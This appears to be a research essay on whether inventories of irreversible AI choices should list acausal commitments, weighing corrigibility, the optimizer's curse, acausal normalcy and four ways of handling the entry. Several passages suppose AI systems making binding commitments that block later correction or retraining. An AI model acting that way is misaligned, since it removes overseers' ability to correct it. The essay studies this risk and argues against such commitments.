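The largest part of the index shows the limits of this evidence. Models judge 1,461 arguments against various positions and are scored on how closely they match human ratings. One researcher rated nearly all the arguments. Other experts also rated some of them, and the raters agreed with each other more closely than the models agreed with them, so the test probably measures skill at spotting bad arguments. An AI with that skill would help greatly with every topic on DiGiovanni's list. But if several positions remain after the bad arguments are rejected, the AI's starting attitude may determine which one it accepts. The reply depends on good reasoning leading to one answer, or at least to answers we would be content with.

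Early human work might also do harm. People who study acausal trade today come from a small community with shared assumptions, and if their work ends up in training data, models could learn their mistakes along with their insights. This is a fair objection to telling AI systems which decision theory is correct, and Nguyen likewise regards steering them towards particular views as a last resort. But leaving the subject alone may not keep the systems neutral. Models already favour one-boxing, although nobody has announced a plan to make them do so, and LessWrong's older posts will still be available. Work that identifies hidden assumptions, as in the Bayesian example, also carries less risk than work that promotes an answer.

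The reply I find hardest to dismiss is that any developer who keeps control of a corrigible system, one that lets people change or retrain it, can correct its attitudes later.

Seventy training steps were enough to shift Kimi's opinions, so another seventy might shift them back. Companies also replace their models several times a year. The experiments give no evidence that today's attitudes are permanent.

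How much this helps depends on whether anyone notices a bad attitude. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the first trusted system has one, and that each of five later generations gives people a separate chance *c* of noticing and fixing it. The chance that it survives is

0.1 × (1 − *c*)⁵.

If *c* is one half, that is about 0.3%, but if *c* is only 5%, it is about 7.7%, and correction has barely helped. For most faults, *c* is reasonably high because something visibly goes wrong. A bad policy towards distant civilisations produces no visible sign, so people would have to find it by examining the system's reasoning, and they would need some idea of what to look for.

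Corrigibility also has to last after people can no longer check the system's work. It fails if the system binds itself before anyone reviews the decision, or if people permanently hand over authority because everything they can measure looks fine. As long as neither has happened, most of DiGiovanni's topics can wait. A developer can postpone choosing between EDT and CDT while the system remains open to correction, but has to decide before deployment whether the system may make commitments that would prevent later correction.

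## What listing these commitments would do to priorities

Developers are more likely to decide in advance whether an AI system may bind itself if that question is on a list of irreversible choices. But readers have limited time and money to spend on the list's entries, so someone could agree that acausal commitments might matter and still want to leave them off.

### How one entry could distort a list

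Reading an entry takes little time. If 10,000 people spend three minutes each on it, they use 500 hours, about a quarter of one person's working year. Changing what people work on takes more time. If the entry persuades five researchers to spend a year on acausal commitments, they use twenty times as many hours as the readers did. The Center on Long-Term Risk estimates that half as many full-time staff work on safe Pareto improvements.

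A sceptic who commented on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* feared this kind of diversion, and another commenter thought something similar had already happened. They thought the warning that advancing AI capabilities is close to the worst thing anyone can do had frightened people out of thinking about alignment in new and concrete ways. Someone else suspected that advancing capabilities had done more harm than missed opportunities had, but thought this would be difficult to study objectively, and nobody in the discussion had measurements.

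Someone who ranks the entries by expected value may also find that the stakes of an acausal entry dwarf those of all the others, as in the Evidentialist's Wager. A funder who followed that ranking might take money away from preventing a coup.

If a list included these commitments, a funder might not know what to pay for. A company worried about cyberattacks can hire people to test its defences, but nobody knows whether generosity towards distant civilisations helps, does nothing or rewards the wrong ones. A strange entry may also make the rest of the list less credible, so an author has several good reasons to leave these commitments out.

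Publicity can upset people too. According to *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, LessWrong's moderators hear about once a month from a new user worried about Roko's basilisk or something like it. In the past, other users often explained why there was no need to worry, and the newcomer replied with an edge case nobody had addressed.

### The optimizer's curse

If an author ranks many choices by her estimates of their importance, the top entries will tend to be less important than she thinks, because overestimates are more likely to reach the top. This happens even if her estimates are too low as often as they are too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler 2006) gave this effect its name.

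If three options are equally good and their estimates have independent normal errors of the same size, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average, and with 30 options by about two. The overestimate is smaller when the true values are further apart, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed when they corrected their original simulations.

The curse also favours whatever is hardest to estimate. The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulated a choice among 30 charities, half of them "grounded" and half "speculative". True effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars in both groups, but errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 for grounded charities and 200 for speculative ones. The highest estimate belonged to a speculative charity 93% of the time, and this was usually the wrong choice. Always picking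 the grounded charity with the highest estimate saved nearly twice as many lives on average as picking the highest estimate overall.

The remedy is to mix each estimate with a prior, which is what one would have expected before making the estimate. Suppose the prior is normal with mean *m* and standard deviation *τ*, and the estimate *V* has a normal error with standard deviation *σ*. The corrected value is

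*m* + *α*(*V* − *m*), where *α* = 1/(1 + (*σ*/*τ*)²).

Suppose the importance of choices around advanced AI has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, in arbitrary units. An author estimates the importance of acausal cooperation at 100, with an error of 50. Her estimate gets a weight of 1/2,501, so the corrected value is 1 + 99/2,501, or about 1.04. She estimates the importance of commitment races between AI systems on Earth at 5, with an error of 1. This estimate gets a weight of 1/2, so the corrected value is 1 + 4/2, or 3. Acausal cooperation looked 20 times as important as commitment races before the correction, but is about a third as important after it.

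This objection is different from the charge of fanaticism. Even someone willing to bet everything on a tiny chance should make the correction, because it concerns how much there is to win.

### When the correction goes wrong

A normal prior with a standard deviation of 1 makes it practically impossible for anything to have an importance of 100. Even if years of research reduced the error from 50 to 10 and the estimate stayed at 100, the corrected value would be only about 2.

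A heavy-tailed prior leaves more room for extreme values. One example is a Cauchy distribution centred on 1, with half of its probability between 0 and 2. It gives about one chance in 150 of a value above 50, and its results are very different:

| Estimate and error | Corrected value, normal prior | Corrected value, Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|
| 5, error 1 | 3 | 4.4 |
| 100, error 50 | 1.04 | 4.5 |
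| 100, error 10 | 2.0 | 98 |

With the heavy-tailed prior, the two entries are almost level, and better research could put acausal cooperation far ahead. Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi discuss the same problem in clinical trials. They point out that people may know a lot about the centre of a prior but very little about its tails, which determine the result when the prior conflicts with the data. They suggest that light-tailed priors, like the normal one here, may deserve to be called "dogmatic".

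Nobody knows which prior suits irreversible choices. Their stakes probably differ by large factors, since a permanent loss of control is far worse than a bad labour market, and this favours a heavy-tailed prior. But estimates of acausal stakes can also be wrong by large factors. If those errors are heavy-tailed too, a very high estimate is again likely to be a mistake.

titotal mentions other difficulties. An uncertain estimate doesn't always deserve a smaller weight, because *α* depends on the ratio of the error to the spread of true values. Errors that estimates share also weaken the curse. For instance, an author who overestimates how long early AI decisions will last may inflate every entry on her list without changing their order much.

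The charity evaluator GiveWell doesn't apply a general correction for the curse, but it multiplies its estimate for deworming by 0.13 because nearly all the evidence for the main benefit comes from follow-ups to one experiment. An author could discount acausal cooperation in the same way, but she would have to guess the factor because there isn't even one experiment.

The optimizer's curse is a good reason to distrust a ranking that puts acausal cooperation first, but it doesn't show that the subject belongs at the bottom. With the heavy-tailed prior, the best use of money might be a little research into whether the value is closer to 98 or to 1.

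### What a list has to claim

Effective altruists often divide the value of extra work on a problem into three factors. Importance is how much good solving it would do. Tractability is how much progress a given increase in effort would bring. Neglectedness is how little effort the problem already gets, which determines how much difference one more person makes. People multiply these factors, so a problem can be very important and still be a poor use of the next dollar.

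An inventory of consequential and irreversible choices is mainly about importance. Its author can list a choice without claiming that anyone should spend money on it, but many readers will treat each entry as a recommendation even if the author says otherwise at the top. Leaving the entries unranked doesn't remove the optimizer's curse, because the author still selects them, and choices whose importance is overestimated are more likely to be included.

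Tractability depends on the task. Working out the correct decision theory and learning what distant civilisations want may both be close to hopeless. Keeping AI systems from binding themselves in the meantime is much easier, because a developer can train and test for that. The objection that nobody knows what would help therefore applies to choosing a policy towards distant agents, but much less to postponing that choice.

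Another objection is that most attempts to influence the far future rely on speculative causal chains. *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* quotes a passage that makes an exception for extinction and other existential catastrophes because they have a "strong and clear" lock-in mechanism, and the post accepts that this seems true. A permanent commitment by an AI system also has a fairly clear lock-in mechanism. We can be reasonably confident that it would last and still have almost no idea whether it would do any good.

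The main reason to list these commitments is that developers may otherwise make them by default, through training that happens to reward certain bargaining habits. An entry doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice this happening, but its readers will at least know what to look for.

### Acausal normalcy

Listing these commitments would take up attention in large part because the subject sounds strange. The AI researcher Andrew Critch tried to make it less exotic in *Acausal normalcy* (2023). In the usual story, civilisation A simulates civilisation B, which is simulating A, and so on, until they reach a bargain. Critch thinks they could agree more efficiently if each side reasoned about the other with a short, self-supporting argument, and he cites a theorem called Payor's lemma to show that this needn't involve an infinite regress.

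Let *x* mean "both sides follow the norm" and ☐*x* mean "there is a proof of *x*". Suppose both sides provably follow the norm whenever there is a proof that ☐*x* → *x*, that is, a proof that proving they both follow the norm would be enough to make them follow it.

1. If *x* is true, then ☐*x* → *x* is true too, whether or not a proof of *x* exists. Anyone with a proof of *x* can therefore turn it into a proof of ☐*x* → *x*.
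2. By assumption, a proof of ☐*x* → *x* is enough for both sides to follow the norm. A proof of *x* would therefore lead to *x*, which is just what ☐*x* → *x* states.
3. Steps 1 and 2 together prove ☐*x* → *x*, so both sides follow the norm.

Neither side has to simulate the other. Critch concludes that a civilisation should worry less about bargains with particular partners and ask which norms most civilisations could accept. He thinks moral philosophers have long been doing roughly this. His leading candidate is respect for boundaries, such as a person's skin, a garden fence or a national border, which others should cross only with consent. Under this norm, aliens should get our consent before they visit Earth.

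Part of *Humans do acausal coordination all the time* treats honesty and integrity as ways of acting on the correlation between one person's choices and another's. One commenter adds that two agents don't need detailed models of each other if both follow the same idea, which can be much simpler than either agent.

If Critch is right, the subject deserves a modest place on a list. He writes that acausal considerations are "not particularly dominant" for most views of AI safety, except that they slightly strengthen the case for familiar values such as nonviolence and honesty. He doesn't expect AI systems to discover and obey the norms automatically, so developers would still have to make the systems safe. He also thinks the norms probably allow civilisations to take their time, because nearly everyone would prefer norms they can discover before having to follow them. This supports postponing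 any commitment, though the argument rests only on what distant agents would plausibly want.

A reviewer of the post agreed that acausal trade would usually rely on abstract reasoning but doubted that the norms would be so familiar, since human moral philosophy reflects human circumstances. Most civilisations might, for example, hate logarithmic spirals for reasons we can't guess. The reviewer also thought that Critch had produced little compelling mathematics about boundaries, that searching for proofs is intractable, and that humanity's treatment of animals might already count as defection. If the reviewer is right, permanently building human norms into an AI system as its policy towards distant agents could also be a mistake.

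A few people told Critch that thinking about acausal trade had harmed the mental health of people they knew. He blames the harm on poor framing, especially too much attention to worst-case trades. A calmer description might therefore reduce one of the harms of listing the subject.

A plain description can also be too dry to attract attention. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes a paper the blogger co-wrote, "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees", which overlapped heavily with Smith and Winkler's and came out a year later. Other researchers have cited the blogger's paper three times in 20 years. The blogger wonders whether the dry title was partly to blame, but concedes that Smith and Winkler's paper was better.

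### Four ways to handle the entry

An author could omit acausal commitments, cover them with a general rule against irrevocable commitments by AI, put them in a separate tier for low-confidence entries, or list them on equal terms with the other entries.

| Treatment | Cost if acausal considerations are empty | Cost if they are real |
|---|---|---|
| Omit them | No attention cost, but a system might still bind itself to pointless gifts | Developers may fix a bad policy by accident |
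| General rule | AI systems can't make some useful binding promises | Nobody looks for harmful policies that don't resemble commitments |
| Low-confidence tier | Some research time and a little credibility | Busy readers skip the tier, so little changes |
| Equal terms | Much more research time and money, and doubts about the other entries | The apparent stakes may tempt someone to commit too early |

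The general rule would be useful even if no distant civilisation exists. It would also slow commitment races and make it harder for one generation of AI systems to lock in the values of the next. Its main drawback is that binding promises are sometimes valuable. Two AI systems might need them to keep a peace agreement, and a system that can't make them may lose a commitment race. An exception for commitments that people have reviewed would reduce this problem.

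Keeping an AI correctable carries a risk too. The sceptic who commented on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* worried that public pressure might lead people to replace a highly capable AI's right answers with wrong ones.

A general rule also wouldn't cover some of what makes the acausal case unusual. It wouldn't stop an AI system from learning too much about distant agents too soon, as Chi Nguyen feared, or from passing on an attitude to decision theory that nobody thought of as a commitment. Developers would be more likely to look for these problems if a list described them, which is the main argument for a separate tier.

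We can roughly estimate when the tier would be worth its cost. Let *q* be the chance that acausal considerations are real, and suppose that the entry has a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing a mistake if they are. For every unit that the entry costs when they are empty, the mistake has to be worth more than

1,000 × (1 − *q*)/*q* units.

With *q* at 8%, the figure for someone who gives each of the five assumptions behind evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) a 60% chance, this is about 12,000. With 20% for each assumption, it is about 3 million. If the tier diverts as many researchers as the entry in the earlier example, it takes up about five working years. In the 20% case, the mistake would then have to waste about 16 million working years for the tier to be worthwhile. Humanity has roughly 3.6 billion workers, so a policy that wasted a thousandth of their labour would waste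 that much in under five years.

The result favors the tier, but it depends on invented probabilities and stakes that nobody can measure, so the optimizer's curse applies to it as well. It also assumes the entry never causes a mistake. If an engineer reads about the enormous stakes and permanently builds cooperation into a system, the entry may do as much harm as it prevents. The entry's wording therefore matters more than its position on the list. The entry should warn against binding a system early and avoid recommending any policy towards distant agents.

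Listing acausal commitments on equal terms makes sense for researchers who already know the field, since they are less likely to dismiss the other entries as a result. For most other lists, the general rule is safer, with a low-confidence tier if the readers include people who could study the subject. Commitment races between AI systems on Earth can go on the main list either way. An author who adopts the general rule can still add a sentence naming agents beyond contact as one of the cases it covers. Readers would get through it in a few seconds, and developers would know that the rule applies to that case too.
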